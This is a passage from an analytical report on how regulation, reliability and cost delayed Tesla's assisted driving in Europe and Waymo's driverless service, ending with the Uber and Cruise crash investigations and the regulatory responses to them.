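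RDW also increased its supervision after the approval. Tesla must report monthly on how the system performs, while European law requires a report once a year. By mid-June 2026, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with, in RDW's words, no "relevant incidents". TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that in late November RDW still had not needed to intervene over such an incident.

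This record is encouraging but provides little evidence about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths for every billion kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres of average driving would result in about 0.1 deaths. A system twice as dangerous as an average driver would very probably have had no fatal crash in that distance either. The figures are stronger evidence against frequent, serious failures.

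In April, RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, but in June it used the more cautious phrase "at least as safe".

### The objections and RDW's replies

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. It asked for the evidence behind RDW's statement that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety". It cited a 2024 review in which the American insurance industry's research institute found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asked what FSD added to the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that European law already requires, how the car could tell that a driver's hands were ready to take the wheel if one was holding a phone, and whether RDW had considered the two NHTSA investigations.

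ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed the risk of overreliance over weeks and months of ordinary use. Overreliance is the tendency of drivers to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB had concluded on 31 March 2026 that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes in the United States.

A more public dispute followed in June. Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics during the approval process, and that independent researchers considered them misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

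RDW replied that Tesla had not misled it, and that it had used European data, checked how Tesla collected them and run its own tests. On the American investigations, RDW says that the European and American versions of FSD use different software and should not be treated as equivalent. It also says that it is limited in what evidence it can publish because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval.

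The answer on Tesla's marketing figures is fairly convincing, since RDW did not depend on them. RDW's choice of comparison group also suits the question of what FSD adds, because recent European Teslas already have the mandatory crash-avoidance systems. But its explanation gives no crash rates for either group, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The argument that the European software is different weakens the American investigations as evidence against it, but also prevents Tesla from using billions of American kilometres as evidence in its favour.

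ETSC also objected to the procedure. In a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it argued that the vote on Tesla's application is in effect a vote on the future of European rules, because a yes obliges the Commission to start changing them for everybody. Yet the committee meets in private, and groups such as ETSC have no formal way to take part. ETSC wanted a public discussion before any vote. It also supported a suggestion by Britain and Japan to pause the UN's work on extending Regulation 171.

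Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB, so it is unclear who would investigate if FSD killed somebody in a country that had merely recognised the Dutch approval. ETSC (2026) reports that RDW told a meeting on 1 July that it would contact that country's authorities to discuss the situation. Europe's approval process was demanding, but its arrangements for what happens afterwards are weaker than those in the United States, which required no prior approval for FSD but has two federal bodies that can investigate it.

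### What changed before the vote

FSD's "speed offset" caused Tesla more trouble with the member states than any other feature. It lets the driver choose how far above the detected speed limit the car may go. RDW had approved an offset of up to 50%, which in principle allows 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Tesla argued that drivers needed to be able to correct the system when it misread a sign, and that a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. A Swedish official, Hans Nordin, wrote to other regulators that he was "quite surprised" to learn of the function, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. In September, ETSC (2026) said that the offset breached both UN and EU rules.

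Germany's transport ministry negotiated the compromise with Tesla in September, agreeing that the car could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. The ministry also considered the name Full Self-Driving misleading, and Tesla offered to replace it. On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved both changes. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and the offset, the amount by which the car may exceed the limit, returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Tesla also made the attention warnings appear earlier and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi.

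The episode suggests that type approval is not always a strict check. RDW had studied the system for a year and a half and approved it with the 50% offset, which was in use on Dutch roads for about seven months before the limit fell. Tesla had to make the change because it still needed votes from European states, and those that objected could withhold their support. In the United States, the recall of February 2023 had also dealt partly with speed limits, but NHTSA first had to persuade Tesla to recall 363,000 cars over faults that Tesla did not accept were defects.

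Recognition of the Dutch approval spread unevenly. Lithuania accepted it within weeks and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark did so on 10 June, even though the Danish motorists' association said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. By early November, ten member states, including the Netherlands, had approved the system, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

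Finland took longer because it had specific safety concerns. In January, Juhola had asked whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Traficom then examined what happens when a car slides and the driver has to grab a steering wheel that is already turning, and how FSD overtakes on winding two-way roads where its cameras cannot see far ahead. Traficom's overall view was still positive, and it noted that FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver. Finland approved FSD on 11 November (Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla Assisted Driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026)). Italy followed by the start of December, bringing the total to twelve.

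The committee's vote has slipped repeatedly. Tesla had hoped for EU-wide approval by the summer, Traficom expected a vote in October, and the meeting is now on 15 December 2026. Germany and Italy support approval, and France, previously one of the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Those three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so approval now looks likely, but Tesla still needs the support of at least 15 states, and the Commission has indicated that the system needs further technical changes first.

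### How much of the gap approval explains

Type approval probably doesn't account for the whole five and a half years, because the dates suggest that Tesla didn't have a European product ready in 2020.

| Period | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to November 2022 | 25 months | FSD was a restricted trial even in North America |
| November 2022 to autumn 2024 | about 22 months | North American buyers could use FSD, but no joint testing with RDW had begun |
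| Autumn 2024 to February 2026 | about 17 months | Tesla and RDW tested the European version |
| February to April 2026 | about 2 months | RDW reviewed the results and decided |

RDW does not publish application dates, so the third period is based on its statement, shortly before the approval, that joint testing had begun about 18 months earlier. The last period is based on RDW's announcement in November 2025 that Tesla was due to show in February that FSD met the requirements. If Tesla kept to that schedule, it waited only about two months for a decision. The approval process accounted for part of the 17 months before that, but Tesla would have needed some of that time anyway to adapt the software to European signs, roundabouts and tram lines.

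The 22 months before testing began are the hardest to attribute. Regulation 171 did not exist then, and testing started at about the time it came into force, which suggests that Tesla was waiting for a suitable rule. If so, approval could account for up to about 40 months of the gap. But Article 39 had been available since September 2020, and Tesla could have applied earlier if it could have shown that FSD was as safe as the rules required. That would have been difficult because the software rolled through stop signs.

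Tesla's launches elsewhere help to distinguish between the two explanations. Tesla introduced FSD in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025. That November it introduced FSD in South Korea for American-built cars that the country accepts under American standards. None of these countries put FSD through an assessment like RDW's, yet their drivers got it only five to seven months before Dutch drivers did. Tesla apparently took until 2025 to bring FSD to most distant markets, whether or not they required approval. In September 2024, Tesla published a plan to launch in Europe in early 2025 if regulators agreed. Its forecasts are usually optimistic, but even if this one was realistic, the delay was little more than a year.

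Approval therefore seems to have delayed FSD for Dutch drivers by about a year, and perhaps 18 months, which is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap. This estimate could be too low if Tesla would have adapted FSD for Europe much earlier under American-style rules. It would be too high if the European version needed all of its 18 months of testing to become good enough. The hardware requirement also suggests that the estimate is too high, because the approved system runs only on Tesla's latest generation of equipment, which in Finland means cars about two years old.

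The effect is easier to measure in other European countries, because the software already existed and drivers in neighbouring countries were using it. Lithuanians waited a few weeks after the Dutch approval, Finns seven months and Italians nearly eight. French and German owners with the right hardware were still waiting in early December, and they lacked only permission and any adjustments their countries' roads required.

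## Waymo and the evidence needed to remove the driver

RDW could accept Tesla's system partly because a person stays at the wheel to correct it. Waymo set out to remove that person, so its car has to be safe enough without help from anyone inside. The company has worked in states that required almost no permits and in California, which required several, so the time it spent waiting for regulators can be roughly separated from the time it spent convincing itself that the car was safe.

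### From 55 test cars to 14 cities

In the early years of its self-driving project, Google tested almost entirely with trained drivers at the wheel. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, reports that Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015 and that the fleet soon numbered 55. In an October 2015 demonstration, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype without a steering wheel. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In late 2017 it began testing minivans near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

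The public service that opened there in October 2020 stayed small for more than two years. Waymo's cars did not complete their first million driverless miles until January 2023 (Waymo, 2023). They drove another 270 million in the next three and a half years.

The mileage figures in the table below are Waymo's own, partly as reported by The Verge and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). The ride counts come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and from Hubbard. The 2026 fleet figures come from Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* and from Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

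| Date | Driverless miles so far | Cars | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | almost none | about 55 | none |
| January 2023 | 1 million | – | 10,000 a week by May |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million | – | over 700,000 in the year |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million | about 600 in the two main cities | – |
| September 2025 | 127 million | – | 250,000 a week in April |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | about 3,000 | – |
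| June 2026 | 271.3 million | at least 3,600 by September | 357,000 a week in California in September |

The fleet is still concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that the San Francisco area has more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while Denver has a few dozen.

### Which steps waited for a permit

| Date | Step | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Tests without a driver near Phoenix | No special permit; Arizona's governor had invited testing in 2015 |
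| January 2018 | Waymo may charge passengers in Arizona | State licence as a ride-hailing company |
| October 2018 | Waymo may test without a driver around Mountain View, California | Permit from the state's motor vehicle department, which had offered such permits since April |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix | Nothing new |
| March 2022 | Driverless rides for employees in San Francisco | Testing permit |
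| November 2022 | Waymo may give the public free driverless rides in San Francisco | Pilot permit from the state's utilities commission |
| August 2023 | Waymo may charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night | Vote by the same commission |
| March 2024 | Waymo may charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles | Approval from the same commission |

By the end of January 2018, Waymo had tested cars without a driver in Arizona and held a licence there to charge for rides. It launched a commercial service that December, but kept a trained driver in most of the cars and did not open driverless rides to everybody until October 2020. The pandemic interrupted the service for some months of 2020, but for most of the 33 months after January 2018, the delay was because Waymo had not yet given its own approval.

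A 2012 California law did prevent driverless testing by requiring a trained driver in every autonomous test car. In late 2017 the state was expected to lift that requirement by about June 2018, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, and it did so in April. Waymo had started running cars without a driver in Arizona only a few months earlier, so the old rule probably delayed it by less than a year. Waymo did not remove the driver in San Francisco until 2022. The city is much harder to drive in than the suburbs where Waymo had first received permission.

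After that, the regulator mattered more. Waymo gave employees their first driverless rides in San Francisco seventeen months before the vote that allowed it to charge the public for such rides. It would have needed some of those months anyway, since it kept a waiting list for ten months after the vote.

Waymo uses an internal safety case to decide whether new software is ready. Before each release, it tests the software against its own acceptance criteria. Waymo says it uses its public crash statistics only as a check afterwards, because it cannot collect them until the cars are already driving without a human driver.

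### How many miles would prove it

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. For comparison, they used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that. If *r* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for such a small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). A fleet can therefore have a clean record by luck. To be 95% confident that luck is not the explanation, the fleet must drive so far that an equally dangerous one would have had only a 5% chance of staying clean. For a confidence level *C*, that means:

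e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, and so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

With *C* = 0.95, the numerator is about 3.0. Dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths, the result would be 250 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet had covered less than 0.5% of that distance in six years. This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

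Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. A fleet could show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do by driving 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone. Large differences also show up faster than small ones, so a company whose cars avoid four-fifths of injuries can demonstrate this with a modest fleet. A company whose cars are slightly safer than human drivers may never be able to show that they are.

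Two things make the problem worse for driverless cars. Only miles without a driver are direct evidence, and a cautious company will not drive many of them until it has some evidence that the car is safe. In supervised tests, engineers have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. The software also changes constantly, and strictly speaking each new version would need its own 275 million miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, arguing that recent ones account for most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too little to analyse.

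Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each car. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the car that started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other car. Such tests are much quicker than driving, but they cover only crashes that have already happened and are only as realistic as the simulator.

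Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles now almost equals the theoretical minimum, but that minimum assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths.

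### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's latest comparison covers driverless miles to June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It compares the crash rate of Waymo's cars with that of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, based on police records. Waymo weights the human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, and counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

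| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

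The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts with a standard method for rare events, treating the human benchmark as exact. The differences are large even at the cautious end of each interval. They are greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. The reduction is only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

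Waymo employees wrote most of this research, and several of their methodological choices affect the result. One is that Waymo raises the human injury rate, because about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison for serious injuries is not corrected this way, which if anything favours the human drivers. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, but in insurance data that Waymo analysed with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars.

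The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis.

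The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system because it requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

These figures also have limits. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as analysts noted in Quartz (2026). The comparison leaves out freeways, and the five areas get hardly any snow. Raw crash counts, by contrast, can make Waymo's safety record look worse than it is. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

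There is enough evidence to say that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but it came too late to inform the company's earlier decisions. When Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, its cars had driven well under a million driverless miles, too few to meet even RAND's threshold for injuries.

People also disagree about how much proof a company should need. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts the views of a neurosurgeon with those of two authors who have a forthcoming book on autonomous vehicles. The neurosurgeon compares Waymo's record to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. One of the book's authors replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. This reply is statistically weak, since a trial compares deaths among treated and untreated patients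 instead of stopping at the first one. It is stronger as an ethical objection, because pedestrians haven't consented to the risk as trial patients have.

### Why 99% is worth little without a driver

Human drivers are more reliable than their reputation suggests. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the engineer Steven Shladover calculates that Americans have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours. That is about 411 years of nonstop driving between fatal crashes and seven years between injury crashes.

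Suppose a driverless car completes 99 of every 100 trips without a serious mistake, and each trip takes 20 minutes. The car makes a serious mistake about every 33 hours of driving. Even if only one in a hundred of those mistakes injured anybody, the car would cause an injury every 3,300 hours, 18 times as often as human drivers have injury crashes.

The remaining errors are the hardest to remove. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus blames "edge cases", unusual situations that are missing from the training data. A person who has never seen a parade can still work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a network may not recognise a dense crowd as people. In August 2023, days after California's vote, one driverless car got stuck in wet concrete.

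Rare situations take a long time even to find. A situation that occurs once in a million miles would have turned up about once in all of Google's testing up to 2015. Waymo's current fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it would encounter the same situation about four times a week.

Marcus took such failures as a sign that machine learning was the wrong technology for driving. The later crash record counts against that view, at least for mapped cities, but he was right that the cars depended on remote staff. These staff ease the reliability problem because a car can stop and request guidance when its software detects that it is uncertain. They cannot help when the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty.

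A chatbot can be useful while being much less reliable than a driverless car needs to be. Let *w* be the time a person needs to do a task alone, *c* the time needed to check the chatbot's answer, and *p* the share of answers that are right. If the person redoes the task whenever the answer is wrong, the average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The chatbot therefore saves time on average when *c* is less than *pw*.

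If an email takes ten minutes to write and one minute to check, a chatbot that drafts it correctly 70% of the time cuts the average to four minutes, and one that does so 99% of the time cuts it to 1.1 minutes. When a draft is bad, the user discards it and loses the minute spent checking it.

In a car, checking means watching the road for the whole trip, so *c* equals *w* and the condition fails at any reliability below 100%. A 99% reliable car may make the trip more comfortable, which is why people buy driver assistance, but it saves the driver no time. The driver saves all of that time at once, when the car becomes reliable enough that nobody has to watch.

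Chatbots lose this advantage when the user cannot or does not check the answer. A wrong drug dose looks much like a right one to a patient. A language model that acts on its own is also more like a self-driving car, because some actions cannot be undone. The comparison explains why companies could sell an unreliable chatbot, but it does not show whether the chatbot was harmless.

### The cost of getting there

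Reliability also determined when robotaxis could make money. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company pays for the driver as well as the sensors, maps and engineering. In early 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which then sold for over $100,000 in the United States. Waymo has since introduced a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, but had only around 300 in service by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

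Bloomberg's fleet estimates and the state's ride count suggest that a Waymo in California gives at most about 170 rides a week. At an assumed $20 a ride, it would earn $3,400 a week. Paying someone an assumed $20 an hour to sit in the car for 16 hours a day would cost $2,240 a week, leaving little for the car, charging, cleaning and remote staff. The business is therefore viable only without a driver. Until then, a developer needs an owner willing to absorb losses. Alphabet's "Other Bets", a group of ventures that includes Waymo, lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion.

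Argo AI was allowed to remove the driver in two states but lost its financial backing. Ford and Volkswagen had invested billions of dollars in the company, and in May 2022 it began driving without anyone at the wheel in Miami and Austin. It closed that October after failing to attract new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford shifted its effort to driver assistance, which it could sell immediately.

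Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024 after about ten years, without explaining why publicly. Bloomberg reported that executives worried about profit margins and that Apple had already lowered its target from a driverless car to driver assistance. Many of the project's staff moved to generative AI, which includes chatbots. Apple's motive is less certain than Ford's, but it had never obtained a Californian permit to test without a driver, so it quit long before regulators could block a launch. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to build a robotaxi business, though Cruise had also lost its permit by then.

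### Whether difficulty and cost are enough

Technical difficulty and cost, even without regulation, can explain most of the wait for the first public service. Arizona had allowed such a service for nearly three years before Waymo opened in Phoenix. Texas has explicitly permitted cars without a driver since 2017, but Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, as IIHS notes.

In San Francisco, regulation probably delayed Waymo by several months, and at most by about a year and a half. Federal rules may have delayed other companies more. Those rules are written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so a maker of purpose-built taxis without them needs an exemption. Waymo avoided needing one by converting ordinary cars.

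Waymo's caution was not independent of the law, which weakens this reading. A company that expects a fatal crash to bring lawsuits, hostile headlines and the loss of its permits will ask for more evidence than its engineers alone might want before it removes the driver. Some of the 33 months in Arizona may therefore reflect fear of these consequences, and permit dates cannot show how much.

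## Three stops after road incidents: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Three driverless-car companies faced pauses or restrictions after incidents on American roads. Uber stopped testing for nine months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because Waymo's cars had driven into roadworks, although they hit nobody. These cases help test whether visible incidents kept driverless cars from launching or only stopped cars that were already on the road.

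### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise it. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

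| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
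| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no known speed or direction. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds without determining that she was crossing the road.

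At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Even under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, the car could have stopped in roughly 140 feet.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it did nothing for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn the operator when it began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled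 the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

This design relied on Vasquez to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

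An emergency call alerted the police within about two minutes. They later published footage from the car's dashboard camera, in which Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the footage, so the evidence most people saw made the crash look harder to avoid than it was.

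Uber halted testing in every city the next day. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests, but its governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed public-road testing on 20 December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour with two people in each car. In Uber's simulation, its revised software recognised Herzberg and braked early enough to avoid her.

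Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the company sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, at the end of 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

### What companies must report, and who can stop them

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars, and that Arizona have experts review applications before allowing tests. NHTSA's main response on reporting, the Standing General Order of June 2021, was narrower. It requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was operating at the time or within the previous 30 seconds.

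Under the original rules, a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. A crash counted as serious if it killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. These rules covered Level 2 cars as well as more automated ones. Companies also had to file monthly reports of minor crashes involving cars at Level 3 and above.

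NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report minor ones that cause $1,000 of damage or less. A tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. These changes reduce companies' paperwork for minor crashes, but they make the figures harder to compare over time, since the number of reported crashes can fall without any improvement in safety.

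The order has larger gaps. It covers only crashes, so a car that runs a red light or drives through roadworks without hitting anything does not trigger a report. It does not collect mileage, an omission IIHS criticised. The reports also depend on what the company knows and chooses to write. A maker whose Level 2 cars transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one whose cars don't, and may look more dangerous as a result.

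California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. The state's utilities commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and suspensions have no fixed length, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). A company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but its cars must stay off the road in the meantime.

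The state also requires a collision form that includes a description of what happened. In 2023, however, Cruise understood this requirement to apply only to cars on a testing permit, and not to cars that a company had moved into public service. For the worst crash in its history, Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form with no account of the accident. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, even if there was no collision.

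### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before stopping again. Cruise later said in a recall filing that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to pull over after one.

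Cruise learned about the dragging quickly. Its support staff reached the scene within 15 minutes, and a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief regulators. These details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission.

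Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. Staff planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to answer any questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, the connection failed. The employee showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed, and nobody from Cruise described the rest of the video to the regulators.

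DMV officials say the video they were shown ended when the car first stopped, while all but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said they had played the full version. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. NHTSA had received it within hours of its own meeting.

Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency asks in its Standing General Order for details of what happened both before and after a crash. A paralegal had prepared the reports with little supervision. For the second, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One colleague, referring only to her condition, said there were none, and the paralegal repeated the original account. Cruise disclosed the dragging in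 its 30-day report on 3 November, after pressure from its owner, General Motors (GM).

By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It issued the order on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order applied only in California, but Cruise then withdrew its cars across the United States. In November it recalled all 950 of them for a software update, Newsday reported.

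GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and cut almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 jobs, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise also faced three financial penalties:

- It paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, after identifying and correcting four incomplete crash reports.
- It paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record.
- It paid $112,500 in a settlement with the utilities commission, having first offered $75,000.

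Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. This conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report did not cover GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024). The firm also did not interview the regulators. In the later criminal case, however, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for the payment and other conditions.

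Cruise never resumed its driverless service. It had returned only to supervised driving when GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. The suspension cost far more than the fines because Cruise still had thousands of employees to pay but no driverless rides to sell. GM attributed the decision to the cost of the business and growing competition. Both problems existed before the crash, but the long suspension made them worse, so it is hard to say whether GM would have kept funding the robotaxis without the suspension.

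### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

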